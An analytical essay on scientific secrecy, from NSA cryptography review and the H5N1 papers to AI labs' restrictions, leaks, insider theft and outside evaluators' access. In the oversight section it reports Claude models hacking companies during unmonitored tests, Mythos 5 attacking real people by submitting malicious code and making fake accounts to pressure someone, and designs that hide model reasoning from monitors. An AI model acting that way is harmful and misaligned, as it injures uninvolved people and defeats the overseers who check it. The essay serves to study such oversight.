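The National Security Agency (NSA), the US counterpart of GCHQ, did not want strong codes published. It feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. In the early 1980s it was also designing machines for use until 2030, so a theoretical advance could shorten the life of a very expensive system.

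In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that presenting papers at a coming symposium on cryptography might be a crime under arms export law. He gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress scholarship, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The institute held the symposium anyway, and nobody was prosecuted. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that some professors presented their graduate students' papers for them, so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing.

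The government also used patent law. After George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him not to describe the invention to anyone but federal agents and told him he could go to prison for two years if he disobeyed. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after public protests.

Inman then asked for talks, and warned that he might otherwise seek a new law. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer rejected compulsory review and, in 1981, recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or delay, giving reasons where possible. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser,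 and could still publish regardless of the committee's advice.

Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted to the NSA by 1982. The agency objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* gives 35 papers for the same period, also with two objections. By 1988, when she wrote it, researchers had submitted more than 500. The NSA would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number" of them. At least one researcher had not published work at the agency's request.

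These figures suggest that the review did little damage to cryptography, but they don't show that it protected much, because nobody outside the NSA knows what was in the papers it objected to. The biggest breakthrough of the period had been published before the review began. The agency worried that another "blockbuster" paper might get through, since journals received papers at the same time as it did.

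An incident in 1987 shows how much depended on the reviewers knowing the field. Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had invented a way for someone to prove her identity without revealing her password, and applied for a US patent. The Army asked for a secrecy order, which the Patent Office had to impose. By then the team had given talks on the invention in three parts of the world, including one at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Colleagues and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA, and the order was lifted within two days. Shamir publicly thanked the NSA for its help.

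Davida had been the only member of the study group to vote against voluntary review. He argued that the country had more to fear from spies and thieves reading unprotected business communications than from foreigners learning about codes. The NSA later took a similar view. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the agency began shifting in the mid-1990s from delaying civilian encryption to helping companies secure their networks, even though this could complicate its own spying.

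### The bird flu papers of 2011

H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September, and both teams submitted papers to leading journals.

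In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials were supposed to find a way to give those details to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but they never set up a workable system. Laboratories watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses needed to know which mutations to look for, and many of these laboratories were in Asia, far from the officials who would have to approve them.

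The board reversed itself in March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing more about the benefits. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government then told Fouchier that sending his paper to *Science*, an American journal, was an export that needed a licence. He objected that basic research was exempt, but applied and received the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included.

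The board's advice and the licence dispute delayed publication of the details by about half a year. Flu researchers also paused this kind of experiment in January 2012, at first for 60 days but eventually for about a year. There is no public evidence that anybody tried to copy the work at the time, so it is impossible to say whether any of this kept the virus from someone who wanted to use it. Removing the methods would still have left the most alarming fact in print, that H5N1 could become airborne in mammals.

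### Which conditions AI shares

Secrecy had the best chance in nuclear physics, where a rival who learned the secret still had to find tonnes of pure material.

| | Nuclear fission | Public-key cryptography | H5N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | Two measuring neutrons from fission in early 1939; soon several national programmes | GCHQ, then at least two American teams within a few years | Two with similar results in the same year |
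| Scarce materials | Pure graphite or heavy water, and uranium | None beyond a computer | Virus samples and a high-security laboratory |
| Public's need for the result | Low during the war | High, for business and private communication | High, for disease surveillance |
| How long the details stayed secret | Up to six years | Less than four years before outsiders published Cocks's method | About half a year |

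AI resembles cryptography in that a researcher can explain many of its methods in conversation, and several companies are working on the same problems. It resembles nuclear physics in that it depends on a scarce resource, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips. But unlike Fermi's graphite measurement, which could not have made German coke any purer, a more efficient training method lets a company do more with the chips it has. A chip shortage might therefore make a rival want American methods more.

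How long a secret needs to last also differs between cryptography and AI. The NSA wanted codes to last for decades, and by that standard GCHQ failed, because it had Cocks's method to itself for only a few years. An AI company trying to stay a few months ahead would consider that a success. But GCHQ had only a handful of competitors, most of whom didn't know they were competing.

AI seems to differ most from the wartime bomb in that the public needs the results. Hospitals and banks need to know when models can break into their software, much as flu laboratories needed to know which mutations to watch for.

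The NSA's system of voluntary review would be hard to extend to all AI research. Wallerstein thought it suited cryptography because a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year, and because the reviewing agency used cryptography itself. AI researchers publish many thousands of papers a year. Voluntary review might work better for the few companies that train the most powerful models, if the reviewers understood the work as well as the NSA's mathematicians understood cryptography.

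These companies should also expect someone to repeat Flerov's reasoning. When Google DeepMind delays papers on generative AI, or a laboratory suddenly stops writing about a training technique, a competitor can infer that the withheld work is important. A company could make this harder by continuing to publish harmless work on the same subject, as Breit's committee did to some extent. More publishing of that kind might have given Flerov less reason to write to Stalin.

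## Whether restrictions preserve a lead in AI

An AI company that keeps a training method secret stays ahead only until a rival works it out or obtains it. Restrictions on travel and conversation can make the method harder to obtain, but they don't stop rivals from working it out themselves. They may also slow the company's own research, so a badly chosen restriction can shorten its lead.

### A formula for the delay

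Suppose a rival rediscovers a secret method at a constant rate of r per month and obtains it through leaks at a constant rate of l per month. If neither rate affects the other, the rival gets the method after an average of 1/(r + l) months.

In a hypothetical example, a rival would need 12 months on average to rediscover a method, so r is 1/12, and would wait 6 months on average for a leak, so l is 1/6. The two rates add up to 1/4, so the mean delay is 4 months. If the company had published the method, the delay would have been close to zero, so it gains about 4 months by withholding the paper.

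Suppose the government also bans the company's researchers from travelling abroad, and this removes a tenth of the leaks. The leak rate falls to 0.15, and the mean delay rises by roughly nine days, to about 4.3 months.

The ban also harms the company's own research, because researchers who never go to conferences miss ideas, and some of them may resign. If that research slows by 3 per cent, the company loses 0.36 months of progress in a year. That is more than the one-time gain of 0.29 months, and the loss grows for as long as the ban lasts.

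The result reverses if the ban slows research by less than about 2.4 per cent, or if it prevents more than about an eighth of leaks. A short ban does better than a permanent one because the loss from slower research takes nine or ten months to exceed the gain from fewer leaks.

This calculation assumes that the capability lead equals the mean delay, which is a large simplification. A rival that has a method may lack the chips to use it, in which case the real lead is longer. The calculation also counts the whole slowdown as a loss to the company, although a rival that depends on the company's leaks would slow down too. It also treats all methods alike, when a single breakthrough might matter more than a hundred small improvements.

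The same 4-month delay can arise in very different ways. These numbers are invented too:

| Average wait for rediscovery alone | Average wait for a leak alone | Mean delay | Delay with a tenth fewer leaks | Delay with no leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 4 months | 4.14 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 4 months | 4.29 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 4.8 months | 4 months | 4.36 months | 24 months |

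Removing a tenth of the leaks never lengthens the delay much. Even if the rival couldn't rediscover anything, a 4-month delay would rise to only 4.44 months. Stopping every leak is far more valuable, especially if the method is hard to rediscover.

### How long the leads are

Nobody can measure r and l directly, but several groups have measured how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI published an average of four months in May 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the lag in months depends heavily on which models one compares.

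The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison of open and closed models by the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

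In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. But AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its own result whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to The Decoder, AISI and its US counterpart CAISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

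Older cases vary as much. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark called WeirdML, finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI then released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model four months later, though it hadn't fully caught up.

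These lags compare only released models. A closed company's unreleased models put it further ahead than the lags show, though a rival may also have unreleased models. The figures also don't show how a follower caught up. DeepSeek's engineers may have worked out how to train a reasoning model themselves, learned part of the method from someone else, or copied some of another model's answers. Each possibility calls for a different restriction.

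### Hiring and copying

Engineers who change jobs take their knowledge of methods with them, usually legally. Reuters' *Microsoft retreats in China* reports that alumni of Microsoft's research laboratory in China include senior leaders at DeepSeek and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. An employer can refuse to send a researcher to a conference, but its travel rules stop applying to her when she resigns. After that it has to rely on her confidentiality agreement, which is hard to enforce against someone who merely remembers which experiments failed.

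Distillation requires only a model's answers, which a developer in Beijing can get from an American model over the internet. Travel bans and reviews of papers don't prevent this because it doesn't involve the model owner's staff. The owner can look for suspicious accounts, limit who may use the model or keep it for internal use.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, also has limits. A headline in The Decoder suggested that it might explain Kimi K3's poor performance on hacking. One plausible reason is that American companies block many hacking requests, leaving few good answers to copy. If so, safeguards against misuse protect part of the lead as a side effect.

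### Two engineers

The two best-documented cases of suspected insider theft both involve someone whom US export law did not treat as a foreign person.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021. According to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During that period, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and circulated a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

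In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

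A travel rule might have helped in this case. Ding visited the start-up in China in late 2022 and later had an intern use his Google badge so he would appear to be at the office. If Google had required him to report foreign trips, he would have had to disclose these or lie. But a travel ban wouldn't have protected the files, because he had been copying them to his own account since May 2022.

The other case is more recent, and no court has decided it yet. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Reuters' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that he had been a permanent resident since September 2020. OpenAI found the thumb-sized device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, about two days after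 someone installed it. AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) adds that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Ding and Alfozan were both permanent residents, so a rule aimed at staff on work visas would have missed them. Reviewing their papers would not have helped either. Better control of files might have stopped Ding, and OpenAI found the device in Alfozan's case by searching its offices.

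### OpenAI's security record

Outsiders may be able to obtain information about a company's AI without an insider's help. A Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, drawing on five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices, reported that some staff had been warning since before ChatGPT launched in 2022 that foreign governments could obtain information about the company's technology fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

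The size and disorder of this repository once gave it some protection, because an intruder would have struggled to find anything. AI agents can now search that much material quickly. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the repository. They told OpenAI, but a government that did the same would presumably have kept it secret.

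OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. It now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. Some of the criticism may therefore be out of date, and most of it comes from unnamed people.

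In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic acknowledged that someone had accessed business contacts and basic user records.

Both companies have since become more careful about their own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among employees. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that people have applied for jobs there under false identities, and that foreign states might pressure staff after they join.

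If hackers can read a company's code from abroad, its researchers' trips to conferences probably account for a small share of the leaks. Preventing a tenth of all leaks, as in the invented example, would then be a fairly good result for a travel ban.

### Where the researchers work

The harm restrictions do depends on whom they drive away. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, examined more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It found that 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led with 46 per cent to China's 27.

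Part of this change may come from secrecy. The study counts people who publish, and companies such as Google have made publishing harder, so some of the best American researchers may have dropped out of the sample. The 2022 edition also used a much smaller sample.

American employers still rely heavily on AI researchers from China. A Paulson Institute study, cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. Carnegie reports that the share had risen by 4 percentage points by 2025, which would make it about 42 per cent. If a restriction drove away one in ten of these people and research slowed in proportion, it would slow by about 4 per cent, which is enough to make a travel ban self-defeating in the invented example.

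Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States have stayed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 Chinese researchers who were working at US organisations in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the country and ten had gone back to China. According to the Carnegie study, the United States gained a net 2,145 top researchers in 2025, while China lost a net 1,729.

The share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. The likely reasons, according to Carnegie, are better jobs at home and tighter American visa rules. These figures predate China's wider exit restrictions of 2026, so they can't show whether those restrictions work.

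DeepSeek shows how much a company can do with people trained in its own country. The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. No American rule on foreign staff could have kept secrets from those researchers, because they had never worked at an American lab.

Microsoft's attempt to move engineers out of China shows how a restriction can backfire. US export controls had cut its engineers there off from the newest technology, and in 2024 it offered some of them jobs abroad. Reuters' sources counted 1,000 offers, while Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions* gave 700 to 800, based on an earlier Wall Street Journal report. Most of the engineers declined. The senior ones who instead joined Chinese competitors took their skills with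 them, but probably few of Microsoft's latest methods, since the controls had limited what they could see.

### The argument from algorithmic secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner worried about leaks from the inside. In 2023, while a researcher at OpenAI, he wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and showed it to some board members after a hacker had taken details about GPT-4. He made a broader case publicly in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that what he called algorithmic secrets (methods for getting more capability out of the same computing power) mattered more at that stage than model weights, and that AI companies were hardly protecting them.

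Preserving a lead is the best argument for secrecy, and events since 2024 have made it stronger in some ways. The United States tries to hold China back by limiting its supply of advanced chips, and a leaked method for using chips more efficiently partly undoes those controls. A rival may also be able to copy such a method from a few pages, whereas a data centre takes years to build.

A lead of a few months can also matter for safety. A company that is comfortably ahead can stop to fix a dangerous model without losing its lead, while one that is barely ahead may feel that it can't. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time, when defenders of computer systems can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

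Aschenbrenner's argument supports keeping methods out of papers and restricting who can see the code, but it gives much less support to travel bans. To get near the last column of the table, a company would have to stop hackers and dishonest employees, and OpenAI's record suggests there is much to improve. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, companies have left the larger leaks open because closing them would slow the work.

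Some defenders of restrictions on people also accept some slowdown. They could argue that one well-informed engineer who moves to a rival may reveal more than thousands of stolen files, because he knows which parts matter. That may be true of a handful of people, and it is a reason for a company to watch those few closely, or to vet them as Just Security's article proposes, but it hardly justifies restricting everyone of one nationality.

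### The reply

In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a US think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, Simon (2026) warns that cutting off educational cooperation could weaken America's supply of talent more than it harms China. He says the United States has had a "capture effect", attracting high-performing students and researchers from abroad. If a restriction sends such a person home, the rival gains a skilled researcher for a whole career, which may be worth more than any one method.

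Simon is writing about universities, where most work is open. His argument is weaker for an engineer who handles the training code of an unreleased model, because her company has something to lose. But the company can limit what she opens, which is less drastic than making her leave.

The other half of the reply is that rivals may find a method themselves. Secrecy helps most when that would take them years. DeepSeek's model came four months after o1-preview, which suggests that some important methods can be found much sooner. This evidence is weak because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much it learned from OpenAI. Even so, with the invented figures in the table's first row, a company that stopped every leak would lengthen its lead by only two months.

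Neither side has good estimates of the two rates. My guess would be worth little here, but the direction is fairly clear.

Withholding a paper on a new method can delay its spread to competitors, and better security could lengthen that delay considerably. Stopping researchers from travelling adds little to that delay or to security, and it risks losing the people who would have found the next method.

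### Capability levels

The formula applies to methods. A test score doesn't give a rival a method, but it may encourage the rival to look harder for one. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that learning the score cuts the average time a rival takes to rediscover the method from 12 months to 10. The mean delay then falls from 4 months to 3.75, so the company loses about a week.

If a company plans to release a model, secrecy about its capability level protects the lead only between the first internal tests and the release, because AISI, Epoch and many others will test the released model and publish the results. The protection could last longer for a model that the company never sells.

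Governments may have other reasons to hide how far their companies have got in AI. In 2025, Chinese officials reportedly feared that researchers travelling abroad would reveal this information. A foreign government that learned it could tighten its chip controls or spend more on its own programme, and the formula doesn't account for either response.

However, hospitals and banks can't use the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured unless someone tells them when a closed model has reached a dangerous level. A company that hides its test results to protect a week of its lead may deprive them of much of their time to prepare.

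## What outside evaluators and regulators are not told

Critics of the restrictions argue that they make oversight late. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseers need to know a model's capability level and its failures before it does harm.
2. The company's staff know these things first.
3. Restrictions stop the staff from telling anyone outside.
4. So overseers find out too late.

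The usual reply is that a company can show its secrets to a regulator or a trusted evaluator in confidence, without any employee having to break a rule. If that works, the restrictions do little damage to oversight, because they block only unofficial channels.

### How early overseers need to know

Overseers who first inspect an AI model at its release can be too late, because some models have done harm before then. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, who told reporters in September that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

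Early warning is less useful to an overseer who can't act on it. METR, for instance, is a nonprofit and can't order a company to stop a test. Late findings can also be useful. METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in more than a month after the event, and it still alarmed people inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later, told The Wall Street Journal that reading it had been a shock. So overseers don't need to know everything beforehand, but a report afterwards is little help if the harm can't be undone.

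### Who knows first

Employees know some capability levels long before anyone else. Researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up came from AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic was using unreleased models for this work and had finished training three of them between July and October.

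Outsiders who saw only the released models could easily have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says they could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who worked outside the companies, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These figures may not measure the same thing, but people without the internal scores were at a clear disadvantage.

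Staff sometimes miss failures, so they aren't always the first to learn of them. Hugging Face itself disclosed the July attack on its servers, and Gioino notes that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag what the company's agents were doing. Looser confidentiality rules wouldn't have helped if OpenAI's employees hadn't noticed.

Outside testers can also find a failure themselves. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press someone into approving it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that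 attacking would harm real people.

The researchers also edited the model's summary of its own work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true, but AISI didn't have to rely on Anthropic to find it, because it had the model under a voluntary agreement and could read the model's raw reasoning. An overseer with such access depends much less on what employees are free to say.

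### The dismissals at OpenAI

It is hard to test whether restrictions keep staff from telling overseers what they know, because people who stay silent leave no record. The best-documented recent case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissal to 1 October 2026.

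The three had worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve this ability. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

By summer 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Such a model might be more capable, but a monitor would have less to read. Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide the reasoning from people. Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

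On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he shared the worry about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Greenblatt automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

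They and the company disagree about nearly everything else.

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke "clear policies" on sensitive information, and their safety concerns played no part | They never received a written explanation; Korbak believes the reason was his warnings about monitoring |
| Leaked designs | It suspected them of passing information about its designs to Greenblatt | All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside |
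| Signal | It hadn't approved the app, but this wasn't the only reason | Balesni and Korbak say managers cited the disappearing messages; Korbak calls these ordinary security practice |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason; she opened one message by mistake and reported it |

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. In a statement reprinted by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three researchers published on 8 October. The company has not said publicly what that breach was, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes how little it would specify.

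It isn't established that any of the three leaked anything, or that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. Balesni later seemed unsure of the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" after a hard summer.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

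A colleague who hears only that Korbak said something wrong to an evaluator can't tell what to avoid saying, though a company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have a grievance against OpenAI, and neither named a colleague who had kept quiet, so their accounts are weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. OpenAI says that its staff debate safety every day and that many researchers there work productively with outside organisations.

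In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR and, by Balesni's account, cleared him to speak to Greenblatt. Staff could talk to outsiders, but they needed the company's permission and had to guess how far it went. An employee who guesses wrong may lose her job, so she has good reason to tell an auditor less than the company would allow.

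### What evaluators learn in confidence

METR's work with Anthropic early in 2026 suggests that confidential disclosure can work. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for the cuts. Readers couldn't see the missing text, but they could learn what an independent organisation thought of its removal.

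The Hugging Face investigation went less smoothly. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's head of safety research, Mia Glaese, wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They found gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Less experienced evaluators might not have noticed the gaps.

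OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the two groups' report. The groups said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that in some drafting and redaction decisions they had considered the risk that a harsher report might deter companies from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident.

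That admission is a problem for the reply about confidentiality, because an evaluator who needs the company's invitation has a reason to be gentle even when the contract gives the evaluator full control of the text. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to and free use of their models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

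### The talks over embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that an evaluator might take secrets to a rival. The talks also covered having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without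 the company's consent.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

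More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed an open letter setting minimum conditions for independent evaluation. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that the leading companies signed in late September includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to carry it out, so the companies and evaluators had to negotiate terms themselves.

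Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the things Anthropic can ask METR to remove. METR can say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

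These terms are good by the standard of the talks ten days earlier, but so far they apply only to METR. Anthropic has three levels of evaluator. Those at the middle level get less access than METR but can publish without approval. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

The exception for architecture may also be wider than it looks. Anthropic's staff may not share architectures with METR anyway, so METR might never see some of the details it would otherwise have to redact. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. That will be difficult if a future design makes the model's reasoning harder to read, the danger the three OpenAI researchers warned about.

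On 9 October OpenAI said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Later that month it disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

METR's November report on Anthropic gives the clearest example of information that matters to both rivals and overseers. The work began before the embedding deal, under different terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

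Anthropic redacted what was making its research faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that most of the speed-up came from letting models run one kind of training experiment unaided. A rival that learned this could set up the same experiments. An overseer would learn that the speed-up depended little on human staff and so might continue, leaving less time to prepare for the next model. METR couldn't publish the evidence for that conclusion without also showing rivals what to copy. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration.

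Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes would be commercially harmful and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

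This seems a reasonable argument for keeping the details out of print, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers disagreed about some of them. Independent experts are most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, and they can't help if they haven't seen it. Withholding clear evidence would do little harm, because readers could rely on METR's conclusions.

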